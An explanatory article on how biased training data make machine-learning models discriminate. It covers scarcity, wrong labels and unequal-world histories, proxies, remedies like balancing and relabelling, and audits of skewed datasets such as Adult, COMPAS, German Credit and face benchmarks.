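# Removing or avoiding biased training data as a remedy for algorithmic discrimination

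## How training data lead a model to discriminate

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when a computer system unjustifiably disadvantages people of a particular sex, race, age, religion or other protected attribute, meaning a characteristic on which law or ethics forbids discrimination. The systems involved screen job applications, score borrowers, read X-rays and write text. Most are machine-learning models, whose decision rules come from a training procedure applied to records of past cases rather than from a programmer. Faulty records can therefore produce faulty rules, and an obvious remedy is to refuse a dataset, delete or reweight parts of it, filter it or correct it. How well these remedies work depends on how the discrimination entered the model.

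### From past records to new decisions

A training record consists of features and a label. The features are facts known at the time of a decision, such as a degree, years of experience or the words of a résumé. The label is the outcome that the model learns to predict. Using many such records, the training procedure looks for a function that turns features into a score. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) defines the ideal score as r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of people with features x whose label was positive. A cutoff then turns the score into a yes or a no. Nothing in this procedure separates useful patterns from objectionable ones. The link between smoking and cancer and the link between girls and liking pink are both patterns in data, and only social norms mark the second as a stereotype.

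A hypothetical firm has records of 1,000 past applicants. It hired 300 of the 600 applicants from group A (50%) and 100 of the 400 from group B (25%). If the records contain only each applicant's group and outcome, the best available score is 0.50 for everyone in A and 0.25 for everyone in B. Any cutoff between those scores accepts all of A and none of B, so a gap of 25 percentage points in the records becomes a gap of 100 points in the decisions. Real applications contain much more information, so a real model can identify strong candidates in both groups. But when there is little evidence about a person, her score still moves towards the average of the people she resembles.

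The table adds a more realistic model, whose results are invented. For simplicity, the model scores the same 1,000 people, though a proper test would use new ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Firm hired | 300 | 100 |
| Hiring rate in the records | 50% | 25% |
| Model selects | 300 | 80 |
| Model selects and firm had hired | 270 | 60 |
| Selection rate of the model | 50% | 20% |
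| True-positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| Precision | 90% | 75% |

The selection-rate gap is the difference between groups in the share who get the favourable decision, here 50% minus 20%, or 30 points. The gap in the records was 25 points, so the model has widened it, an effect known as bias amplification. The true-positive gap is the difference in the share of deserving cases the model selects, where "deserving" for now means hired by the firm. The model selects 270 of 300 such people in A and 60 of 100 in B, so this gap is also 30 points. Having no such gap is called equal opportunity. Precision is the share of the people the model selects who had been hired, which is 270 of 300 in A and 60 of 80 in B. When base rates (the true share of each group that has the outcome) differ, a model generally cannot equalise all of these measures at once.

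Two of the three measures depend on the labels being correct. Suppose the firm's managers wrongly rejected another 100 people in group B who would have done the job well. Group B then had 200 deserving applicants, and the model selected between 60 and 80 of them, depending on how many of its 20 extra picks were among those wrongly rejected. Its true-positive rate in B drops from 60% to between 30% and 40%, but no test against the firm's own records would reveal the drop.

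### Three faults

Hiring rates of 50% and 25% can have different causes. One is that group B is missing or scarce in the data. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, gave the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission the example of older workers. If the few older employees who excel at a job have different credentials from the many younger ones, a model will put more weight on the younger group's credentials and pass over good older applicants. A rule that fits the majority can even mislead when applied to a minority. For example, an uncommon name is a fair sign of a fake account in a culture that uses few names, but not where unique names are normal. The way data are collected can also make a group scarce. Boston's Street Bump app collected pothole reports from smartphones, so it received fewer reports from poorer districts and from those with many elderly residents.

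Labels can also be wrong more often, or in a more harmful direction, for one group. Managers may underrate disabled employees who perform as well as their colleagues, and a model trained on those reviews will reproduce the underrating. Police data have a related defect because arrests are used as a proxy for crimes. In a 2016 study described by Barocas and colleagues, Lum and Isaac applied a published predictive-policing algorithm to records from Oakland. It would have targeted Black people for drug policing at roughly twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate. In the simulation, arrests resulting from the algorithm's predictions were then added to its data, which concentrated policing further.

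The hardest kind of history to deal with is one in which accurate records reflect an unequal world. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would quit, found that distance between home and work was among the best predictors. The records were correct, but American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, so distance tracks race, and Evolv dropped the factor. Barocas and Selbst describe such models as "too good" because their accuracy causes the harm. A firm's hiring rates alone cannot show which kind of history it has, and the choice of remedy depends on this.

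Wrong labels seem to make a model discriminate more than underrepresentation does. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) altered the training data in seven standard datasets, either deleting records of the disadvantaged group or switching some or all of its positive labels to negative. They then measured the gap between groups in true-positive rate on unaltered test records. In Adult, a set of 1994 US census records used to predict income above $50,000, the gap between men and women was initially 0.08. It rose to 0.09 when 80% of the women were deleted and to 0.21 when all of them were. Relabelling 20% of the high-earning women as low earners also produced a gap of 0.21, and relabelling all of them produced 0.55. For chest X-rays, the gap between the sexes rose from 0.01 to 0.06 when all women were deleted, and to 0.48 when all their positive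 labels were switched.

These results have limits. Switching labels made no statistically significant difference in the recidivism and employment data. The test records kept their original labels, some of which may be wrong. Scarcity presumably had little effect because a rule fitted to one group mostly worked for the other, which is not true in the case of the older workers. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using the finding as an excuse to neglect inclusion. Still, it undercuts the common assumption that adding more people from the disadvantaged group is the main remedy. When a fifth of the positive labels were switched, leaving the group out of training altogether produced a smaller gap than including it did in six of eight comparisons, although the difference exceeded its standard deviation in only one of the six.

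### Why deleting the protected column is not enough

Many people first propose deleting the column that records sex or race, an approach researchers call fairness through unawareness. It addresses only disparate treatment, one of the two main ideas in US discrimination law. Disparate treatment means deciding by the protected attribute itself, or discriminating on purpose. The other idea, disparate impact, means that a formally neutral practice falls harder on one group and that, as *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) summarizes it, the disparity is unjustified or avoidable.

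The best-known failure is Amazon's experimental recruiting tool. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that the company trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon made the tool neutral to those terms, but this did not guarantee that the models would not find others. They already favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed". The company eventually disbanded the team, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs.

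The women's colleges were proxies, which are features other than the protected attribute that help predict it. Many weak proxies together can predict the attribute well. If n independent, normally distributed features each differ in average by δ standard deviations between two equally large groups, the best guess of a person's group is right with probability Φ(δ√n/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For δ = 0.2, the guess is right 54% of the time with one feature and 84% of the time with a hundred, and a browsing history easily contains that many.

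To measure the strength of the proxies, researchers remove the protected attribute from the features, train a classifier to predict it from the rest, and test the classifier on new records. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ceccon and colleagues obtained values from 0.68, for race in employment data, to 0.998, for sex in chest X-rays. In the Adult dataset, the AUC for sex was 0.93, and they had to cut the features from thirteen to six to lower it to 0.57.

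Information about sex is at least as hard to remove from free text. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) used 709,000 real résumés from eight US firms and paired men with women of similar experience, education and skills. A simple word-based classifier guessed sex with an AUC of 0.85. Removing names and contact details lowered that to 0.78, and also removing gendered words and hobbies lowered it to 0.75, but a stronger language model reached 0.82 on the same stripped text. Deleting the words most predictive of sex in batches lowered the AUC to about 0.7 before a separate model that predicted callbacks began to perform worse. That figure is probably too low, because they did not retrain the sex classifier after each deletion, and a retrained one might have found other signals in the remaining text.

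Language models can add clues to a protected attribute when they write a text, even if the source material contained none. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had several models write German résumés from 30 anonymous job-seeker profiles, changing only the name. After they removed the names and neutralised gendered nouns, a classifier still predicted the name's gender with an AUC of 0.90 on GPT-4o-mini's résumés. The strongest clue was the gender-neutral word *Fachkraft* ("specialist"), which the models used more often under women's names. Predictions of whether the name was of German or Turkish origin were close to chance.

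A high AUC means that a model could reconstruct the attribute, but the model may not do so, or may do so without harming anyone. Reconstructing it helps the model predict the labels when they differ by group in ways that the other features do not explain. Consistent with this, Ceccon and colleagues found that switching labels did the most harm in datasets with a proxy AUC above 0.9, and that the harm shrank as they removed the strongest proxies.

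Deleting the group column from training data can help, but much depends on which other variables the model has. Standard demonstrations sometimes overstate the failure of deletion. Stanford's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course chapter, simulates 5,000 people with a group, an ability score and a postcode-like proxy. A model that uses all three variables predicts a difference of 0.105 between the groups, while a model that uses only the proxy predicts 0.147. The chapter concludes that hiding the group widened the gap, but the second model also lacked the ability score. If only the group column is removed, the simulation's equations imply a gap of about 0.04.

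Deleting every proxy is rarely a solution either, because a proxy can also carry relevant information. For example, the age at which someone began to program correlates with sex, but it is also evidence of how well that person programs. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to determine how closely a relevant feature must correlate with group membership before it becomes worrisome. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone describes a legal paradox in which a decision-maker must ignore the protected attribute to avoid disparate treatment but consider it to avoid disparate impact.

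### Harms of allocation and of representation

Discrimination in hiring is an allocation harm. Yan, Piech and colleagues (2021) say these harms occur when systems "unequally extend or withhold opportunities, resources, or information", which covers loans and school places as well as jobs. A system that performs poorly for one group can also cause this kind of harm, as when a missed diagnosis leaves a patient without treatment.

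Harms of representation come from how a system portrays a group, even if no one loses a job as a result. Turkish has a gender-neutral pronoun, so a program translating from Turkish to English has to choose "he" or "she". Barocas and colleagues report that two factors almost perfectly predict its choice for dozens of occupations: the actual share of women in the job, and the habit of writing "he" when the sex is unknown. The harm here comes from an association in the data between a group and a concept, such as women and nursing. It can't be fixed by equalising hiring rates, and often there are no labels to correct.

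One system can cause both kinds of harm. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), Abeba Birhane describes research by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models associated African American dialect with old racist stereotypes, even when the text did not mention race. An employer that used such a model to sort applications would let those stereotypes influence how it allocates jobs.

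### The available remedies

A developer can deal with biased data in four ways. The first is to reject or replace the dataset. The firm, for example, could set aside its hiring history and collect evidence of how people perform in the job. The second is balancing, which means deleting, repeating or reweighting records until chosen group statistics match a target. The firm could keep its history but balance it so that both groups have a hiring rate of 40%, the overall figure. The third is filtering, which discards documents or images that a word list or a classifier marks as harmful or poor. It is used mainly on the huge web collections behind text and image generators, where nobody can examine the items one by one. The last is to correct the labels. The firm would have to reassess the 300 people in group B whom its managers turned down, and ideally the 300 they turned down in group A as well.

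## Deciding whether the data are wrong or the world is unequal

Suppose, for simplicity, that the managers hired no unqualified applicants. The hiring table still fits two different histories. In one, half of the applicants in each group were qualified, and the managers turned down 100 qualified people in B. In the other, B had only 100 qualified applicants, the managers hired all of them, and every record is correct.

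| | Wrong labels | Unequal world |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified in A | 300 of 600 | 300 of 600 |
| Qualified in B | 200 of 400 | 100 of 400 |
| Qualified people in B whom the firm rejected | 100 | 0 |
| Hiring rates in the records, A and B | 50% and 25% | 50% and 25% |

A group's hiring rate h is then the share who are qualified, q, times the share of qualified people whom the managers hired, c. For group B, h = 0.25, which could be 0.5 × 0.5, 0.25 × 1, or 0.4 × 0.625, a mixture of both histories. The records can't determine q and c because they give only one equation for the two unknowns. Adding columns to the table doesn't help, because for applicants with any given features the records still give only the product. Ten times as many records would make h more precise but still wouldn't separate q from c.

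Summary measures of bias have the same limitation. AIhub's *A principled approach for data bias mitigation* (2026) presents "uniform bias", the percentage by which a group's success rate falls below the overall rate. In the Adult census data, about 24% of all people but 11% of women earn above $50,000, so the uniform bias for women is roughly 55%. For group B it is (40 − 25)/40, or 37.5%, in both histories. The article acknowledges that an expert might decide that a difference "reflects a genuine societal pattern rather than discrimination".

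The effect of balancing the records depends on which explanation is correct. Suppose the firm balances them so that a new model selects 40% of each group, or 240 people from A and 160 from B, and that the model ranks people perfectly within each group. If the labels were wrong, the model selects 80% of the qualified people in each group, so there is no true-positive gap. If the world is unequal, it selects all 100 qualified people in B along with 60 unqualified ones, while turning down 60 qualified people in A. The true-positive rates are then 80% in A and 100% in B, so balancing has created a 20-point gap in B's favour.

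### Assumptions about people and records

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) describe this problem in general terms by distinguishing three spaces. The construct space holds what a decision ought to depend on, such as an applicant's real ability. The observed space holds measurements, such as a test score, and the decision space holds the outcomes. Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so any proof that a method is fair depends on an assumption about that space.

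One such assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the difference between any two people in the records is within some small ε of the real difference between them. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of real ability, even if their records differ. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) states both more simply, using Y for the recorded outcome and Y′ for the true one. The first assumption is then that Y′ = Y, and the second is that Y′ is statistically independent of group membership.

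Each assumption supports a different kind of method. If the records are reliable, it is fair to treat people with similar records similarly, though a yes-or-no cutoff will always separate some people who are nearly identical. If the groups are equal, giving them the same distribution of decisions is non-discriminatory. Friedler and colleagues show that each method fails under the other assumption. Equalising decisions between groups that really differ means passing over better-qualified people, like the 60 in group A. If measurement has lowered one group's records, treating similar records similarly carries that error into the decisions.

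Friedler and colleagues interpret methods that alter the data before training as attempts to reconstruct the construct space, meaning the true traits a decision should depend on, by assuming that everyone is equal. A firm that balances its hiring data is therefore assuming, perhaps without realising it, that the groups are equal and its records misrepresent them. But Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of "we're all equal". The groups may differ at the time of the decision because of causes outside anyone's control, such as the quality of local schools, and the decision-maker may choose to disregard that difference. Under this reading, the argument for balancing is moral, so it could not be refuted by showing that every record is right.

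The framework's weakness is that neither assumption has to be true. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge that distorted measurement can add to a real difference, as in the mixed case where 40% of group B is qualified. Their guarantees cover only the two extremes, and many real datasets probably lie between them. Evidence can still make one assumption more credible. For example, Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college entrance test, function differently for African American students, which is a reason to distrust a gap in those scores.

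### Where the fault enters

Knowing the possible sources of harm makes such evidence easier to find. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, list seven, three of which concern the data and correspond to the three faults described earlier. Representation bias is their term for scarcity, measurement bias for badly chosen or recorded features and labels, and historical bias for an unequal world that the data record correctly. The other four arise when developers build, test and deploy the model.

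Two hypothetical colleagues illustrate the difference. A medical researcher's model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her co-worker's model rates women as less suitable for a job, so he too collects more records of women. Nothing changes, because his labels are ratings by human assessors and the same assessors rated the new records.

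A remedy therefore has to act on the step that caused the fault. Better sampling helps with representation bias, but only if the features and labels are acceptable. Measurement bias calls for different labels or a better way of assigning them. Historical bias is harder to remedy. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), an earlier version of their framework, Suresh and Guttag expected that changing the sampling would not help. By 2021 they thought that deliberately over- or under-sampling some cases might work, since the resulting dataset would no longer mirror the world.

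Whether a gap counts as historical bias depends on the assumptions above. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a relevant variable depending on a protected attribute when "in principle it should not". Someone who believes that what you see is what you get may regard the same gap as a legitimate difference. The 2019 framework gives the example of an image search for "CEO" at a time when women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. Results with 5% women would have been accurate, but Google chose to show a higher proportion. It could not have determined whether to do so by auditing the photographs.

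### Testing a dataset from the inside

Confusing scarcity with wrong labels can be a serious mistake, since Ceccon and colleagues found that wrong labels do more harm. The table shows the average true-positive gap over ten runs for each of their eight tests, two of which used the Adult dataset. They used logistic regression for the tabular data and neural networks for the images. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from the unaltered data.

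| Data and grouping | Unaltered | 80% of the group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of its positive labels switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, sex | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21* | 0.21* |
| Adult income, marital status | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29* | 0.43* |
| Recidivism, race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Community crime rates, race | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Employment, race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
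| German credit, age | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06* | 0.09* |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16* |

Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group never changed the gap by more than 0.03. Switching a fifth of that group's positive labels widened the gap in seven of the eight tests, four times significantly. Leaving all unmarried people out of the Adult dataset narrowed the gap. This pattern may not hold for other kinds of data. In face analysis, having little data on a group seems to have mattered much more.

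Ceccon and colleagues also propose three measures that a developer can compute without any outside data. For under-representation, they subtract the disadvantaged group's share of the records from the advantaged group's share, which gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for the hiring firm. For proxies, they use the AUC test described earlier. For label bias, they use what they call the separation difference:

SD = ½ [P(A⁺ > B⁻) − P(B⁺ > A⁻) + AUC(A) − AUC(B)]

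A is the advantaged group, and P(A⁺ > B⁻) is the probability that a model trained on the records scores a random positive case from A above a random negative case from B. AUC(A) is the same probability with both cases drawn from A. Suppose the two cross-group probabilities are 0.95 and 0.75, and the AUCs are 0.90 in A and 0.80 in B. The differences are 0.20 and 0.10, so SD = ½ (0.20 + 0.10) = 0.15. The reasoning is that wrong labels make B's positive and negative cases harder to tell apart. If the firm rejected 100 people in B whose records look just like those of the 100 it hired, no model can rank the hired above the rejected.

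When Ceccon and colleagues added each fault to the data, the matching measure rose and the other two stayed fairly flat. The main exception was the recidivism data, where the separation difference barely changed when they switched labels.

That result is useful, but it doesn't solve the problem of the two histories. Features can predict outcomes poorly for one group even if every label is right, as with the older workers whose credentials differ from their younger colleagues'. The measure can also fail to detect biased labels. If managers had rejected everyone in B who held a certain degree, a model could learn the rule perfectly, and the separation difference might stay low. In the unaltered Adult data, the measure indicates considerable label bias against unmarried people, about 7% of whom earned above $50,000, compared with 45% of married people. The census seems unlikely to have misrecorded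 incomes on anything like that scale. Ceccon and colleagues themselves say that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data in which groups differ.

The design is also limited because five of the seven datasets are tabular, the experiments compare only two groups at a time, and the measures have no thresholds for how much bias is too much. The "unbiased" test sets were just random samples of the original data, so any errors in the original labels also distort the gaps in the table.

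### Evidence from outside the dataset

A sensible first step is to trace who made each record and why. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a company that counts errors at several factories but monitors one of them more strictly. That factory will appear to make more errors, which may lead to more monitoring. Similarly, a medical record of "diagnosed with condition X" depends on a doctor recognising the condition, and doctors miss some conditions more often in some groups. A label like this, which records someone's judgement, needs more checking than one that records an event. At the hiring firm, tracing the records would mean finding out who read the applications, what the readers could see, and whether "rejected" includes people who withdrew or never got an interview.

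The next check compares each group's share of the data with its share in a census or survey. The census or survey should cover the people on whom the system will be used, so data that represent Boston well may not suit Indianapolis. Data that pass this check may still include too few people from a small group. For example, pregnant people might make up 5% of a perfectly drawn sample of adults aged 18 to 40, and a model could still learn too little about them. The check also doesn't test whether the labels are right. For that, the firm needs an outside estimate of q, such as the share of each group that holds a relevant licence. This estimate is imperfect too, because applicants may differ from licence holders.

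Re-labelling a sample blind is more direct. The firm draws rejected applications from both groups, hides the original decision and everything that reveals the group, and asks new assessors to judge them. Suppose these assessors pass 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones. They would pass about 20 of 60 rejected applications from B if the labels are wrong, and about 6 if the world is unequal. They would pass about 6 of 60 from A in either case, which gives the firm a baseline. Sixty applications per group are enough here only because the two histories would produce such different results, and a mixed history would need a larger sample.

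New assessors may share the old ones' prejudices, and résumés reveal sex even without names. Choosing assessors who know the context can help. Suresh and Guttag describe researchers who studied tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago and hired people from the community to interpret them. Some phrases that would look aggressive elsewhere were lyrics by a local rapper.

The firm can also reverse the test by keeping the application fixed and changing the name. In a field experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical apart from the names. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer. A difference like this can't come from qualifications, so it is evidence about c alone. It describes only the managers who took part, though, and the firm's older records may reflect other managers' decisions.

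The last check is to measure the outcome in a way that doesn't depend on the people who made the original labels. Arrest counts and health spending are poor choices because they depend partly on how police and hospitals treat a group. In hiring, the obvious measure is job performance, but the firm observes it only for the people it hired. Everyone it hired was qualified in both histories, so their performance would look the same in each. The firm would have to learn about the people it rejected, for instance by following their later careers or giving a random sample of them a trial. This evidence is expensive, and Ceccon and colleagues recommend using scarce, well-labelled records for testing models before using them for training.

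### Images of workers and words for jobs

The ages of women in online images and videos are one example of distorted data. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos. Women appeared younger than men, although US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce. In the largest part of the study, paid coders judged the sex and age band of each person in 657,035 Google images for 3,495 occupations and social roles.

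Guilbeault and colleagues checked in two ways whether the coders had misjudged women's ages. They gave coders faces of people whose ages were known and found no difference in accuracy by sex. They also used photographs of celebrities, whose ages could be calculated from their birth dates and the dates the pictures were taken. The women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men in pictures from the film site IMDb, and 5.35 years younger in pictures from Google.

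The comparison with the census is weaker because no census table gives age by sex for individual occupations, so the researchers had to group 867 matched occupations into five broad industries. In production and in services, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but in Google's images the men were older. In sales, natural resources and management, the images showed a larger age gap than any census year. Even with such broad categories, the reversals in production and services are hard to explain if the images accurately reflect the workforce.

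Still, the celebrity photographs record true ages, and Guilbeault and colleagues think the age gaps probably reflect hiring and status in the entertainment business. The images may be an accurate sample of film stars, but they are a skewed sample of working people. This is largely what Suresh and Guttag call representation bias, so a developer who wants pictures of ordinary workers has a reason to resample them. Leaving the distortion in place could affect hiring. In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for named applicants. It made applicants with women's names 1.6 years younger than those with men's names and gave them 0.9 fewer years of experience.

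Associations between words and jobs, by contrast, often match the facts. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers calculated from the words that appear around it. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers, so researchers can measure whether "programmer" is closer to "man" or to "woman". From a standard embedding trained on web text, they could recover the proportions of women in different occupations. The journal version, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, refers to "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases". *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) found that such associations also followed the rise in women's share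 of occupations over the decades.

If text links nursing with women because most nurses are women, there is no false record to correct. A developer who weakens the link deliberately makes the dataset differ from the world. But a close correlation between the associations in text and women's actual shares of jobs doesn't prove that the associations are the right size. If women's shares of three jobs were 20%, 50% and 80%, and text portrayed them as 0%, 50% and 100%, the correlation would be perfect even though the text considerably exaggerated the differences between jobs. A developer should therefore compare the levels as well, which is difficult with embeddings because their distances have no natural unit.

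Some associations can't be checked against facts, because no census could show, for example, which names are pleasant. The same embedding placed European American names closer to pleasant words than it placed African American names. The effect size was 1.41 out of a maximum of 2, nearly as large as the 1.50 for flowers over insects. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues call harmful associations of this kind prejudice, and argue that an algorithm can't separate prejudice from the other regularities of language because only its consequences set it apart.

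## Datasets known to be skewed

Other people may have already audited a public dataset that a developer plans to use. The table lists widely used datasets with a measured skew.

| Dataset | Main use | Measured skew | Known effect | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Predicting income above $50,000 | Cutoff is the 76th percentile overall but the 89th for women | Models look unusually accurate on women | Standard benchmark |
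| COMPAS | Predicting re-arrest | Re-arrest rate of 45.1% instead of 36.2% | Inflated precision | Standard benchmark |
| German Credit | Predicting bad loans | 30% bad loans by design; sex unrecoverable | Comparisons by sex are unreliable | Corrected version exists; faulty one still on offer |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) | Face recognition | About 78% male, 84% White | 32-point accuracy gap between the sexes | More balanced sets exist |
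| IJB-A | Testing face recognition | 79.6% lighter-skinned | Overall scores can hide errors on darker skin | More balanced sets exist |
| CelebA | Face attributes | About 58% women, all celebrities | Gender errors in both directions | Still used for training |
| ImageNet, Open Images | Object recognition | 45% and 32% of images from the US | Weaker recognition of some foreign scenes | In use; ImageNet lacks most of its old person categories |
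| LAION-400M | Training on images with captions | 42% men, 35% women | Predicts much of the variation in models' gender bias | Used in research |
| Common Crawl word vectors | Language processing | Name–pleasantness effect size of 1.41 out of 2 | Prejudiced associations | Fixed files |
| WebText (pages linked from Reddit) | Training language models | 67% of US Reddit users were men | Not isolated | Original never released |
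| Wikipedia biographies | Training language models | About 15% women in 2014, 20% a decade later | Not isolated | Still changing |
| Google News word vectors | Language processing | 29 of 150 analogies stereotyped | Stereotyped analogies | Fixed file |
| CheXpert | Reading chest X-rays | 41% of images from women | Small in tests on similar data | In use |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | Recognising skin conditions | 3.6 images of the lightest skin for each of the darkest | Small in tests on similar data | In use |
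| Genome-wide studies | Scoring disease risk | 79% of participants of European descent | Much less accurate scores for people of African descent | Still mostly European |

### Three tabular benchmarks

Adult, COMPAS and German Credit matter because researchers use them to decide which remedies for bias work, though few companies would deploy a model trained on them. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed 558 articles on fairness and found Adult in 118, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) later found Adult in 48 of 95 studies, and two papers from January 2026, *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* and *FairRF*, still tested their methods on all three.

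The Adult dataset comes from a careful, representative census survey, but its main fault is its label, which records whether a person earned more than $50,000 in a year when the median income was $26,000. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Retiring Adult* that this cutoff was the 76th percentile of all incomes, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A rule that predicts a low income for everyone would therefore be correct for 76% of all people and 89% of women. Their logistic regression was correct for 85% of all people, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. Its accuracy is highest for the groups that usually fare worst, but for women it is only about four percentage points more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone.

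Ding and colleagues tested how much the cutoff matters by rebuilding the dataset from census records that give exact incomes. They varied the cutoff between $6,000 and $70,000 and applied three methods for equalising selection rates. Equalising the rates reduced accuracy considerably more with a cutoff near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. A researcher who uses only the standard version will probably underestimate how much fairness reduces accuracy. High cutoffs also leave so few positive cases that true-positive rates are hard to compare reliably. The gaps that Ceccon and colleagues found in Adult might also have been different with another cutoff.

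The COMPAS dataset contains a processing error that overstates how often defendants were arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica compiled it to audit a commercial score used in Broward County, Florida, to predict which defendants would reoffend. They wanted to know whether each person was arrested again within two years, but their records ended on 1 April 2016, so someone who entered the data in autumn 2014 had been observed for only about eighteen months. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) shows that ProPublica dropped these late entrants if they had not been arrested again but kept them if they had. As a result, the dataset included 998 too many people with a new arrest, which raised the two-year rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

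This error affects some measures of fairness but not others. The false-positive rate, which was central to the dispute over the score, uses only people with no new arrest, so the extra records can't change it. They do change precision. Suppose a model flags 60% of the people who are arrested again and 30% of the rest. Its precision is 62% if the re-arrest rate is 45.1%, but 53% if the rate is 36.2%.

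Even without the 998 people, the dataset uses arrests as a proxy for crimes, as the Oakland police data does. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *It's COMPASlicated* that many of the features have the same defect because they summarise earlier arrests. They quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalled that "Black men were arrested all the time for trivial things", so three past arrests meant less for a Black man than for a white one. The dataset also lacks outcomes for people who stayed in jail, since they had no chance to be arrested again.

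A method that equalises true-positive rates on COMPAS equalises the rate at which it identifies people whom the police re-arrested. In Friedler and colleagues' terms, it is fair in the observed space, but its fairness in the construct space remains unknown. Bao and colleagues doubt whether criminal justice data can serve as a generic benchmark. Their doubt seems justified for claims about real courts. COMPAS is less of a problem for a researcher who only wants to check that an algorithm runs as intended, though simulated data would also work and would have labels that are known to be correct.

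German Credit describes 1,000 loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. It covers only people the bank had agreed to lend to, and its compilers deliberately overrepresented bad loans. Its worst fault is in the code table, where the original documentation assigned each code for combined sex and marital status to a single sex. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), the corrected release, single men share a code with women who are not single, so nobody can recover the borrowers' sex. Another code was reversed, which made it look as if fewer than 5% of the borrowers were German. Fabris and colleagues found that researchers were still using the dataset to compare the sexes years after the correction. The UCI Machine Learning Repository still offers the original.

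*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) tested seven remedies and an untreated baseline on 44 tabular datasets. Different choices of protected attribute gave 136 scenarios, and five repetitions of each produced 5,440 models. No remedy was consistently best, and the rankings changed considerably from one scenario to the next, so a developer should not choose a remedy because it performed best on a single dataset such as Adult. In many cases a remedy changed the scores by no more than 0.01. The dataset property that mattered for every remedy was how well the other features predicted the protected attribute, which fits Ceccon and colleagues' finding about proxies.

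### Faces

Most of the older face datasets came from newspapers, film sites and web searches, so they contain the people those sources photograph. Han and Jain estimated in 2014 that LFW, which came from news photographs, was 77.5% male and 83.5% White. IJB-A was meant to be more diverse, but *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that 79.6% of its subjects had lighter skin, as did 86.2% of those in Adience, another benchmark.

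A skewed test set does harm even if nobody trains on it. If a system misclassifies 1% of lighter-skinned people and 20% of darker-skinned people, its overall error is about 5% on a test set with IJB-A's composition and 10.5% on an evenly divided one. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set and used it to test three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. MIT Media Lab's press kit for the study gives error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. These figures don't prove that skewed training data caused the errors, because Buolamwini and Gebru tested only the finished products.

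*FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) provides better evidence on the cause. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained the same kind of neural network on several face datasets, including a version of LFW and a new dataset that they had balanced across seven racial groups. They tested each network on new photographs from Twitter, news outlets and protests. The network trained on LFW was 32 percentage points less accurate on women than on men. For the network trained on the balanced dataset, accuracy differed by less than one point between women and men, and between White and non-White faces.

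Size might explain part of this, since the LFW version had only about 13,000 images and the new set had 108,501. But when Kärkkäinen and Joo cut their set to 9,000 images, it still produced a more accurate network than the other datasets, including CelebA, which has 200,000. The datasets also drew on different sources of photographs, so racial balance may not be the only cause of the higher accuracy. Still, the results show that scarcity can matter much more for faces than it did in the tests by Ceccon and colleagues.

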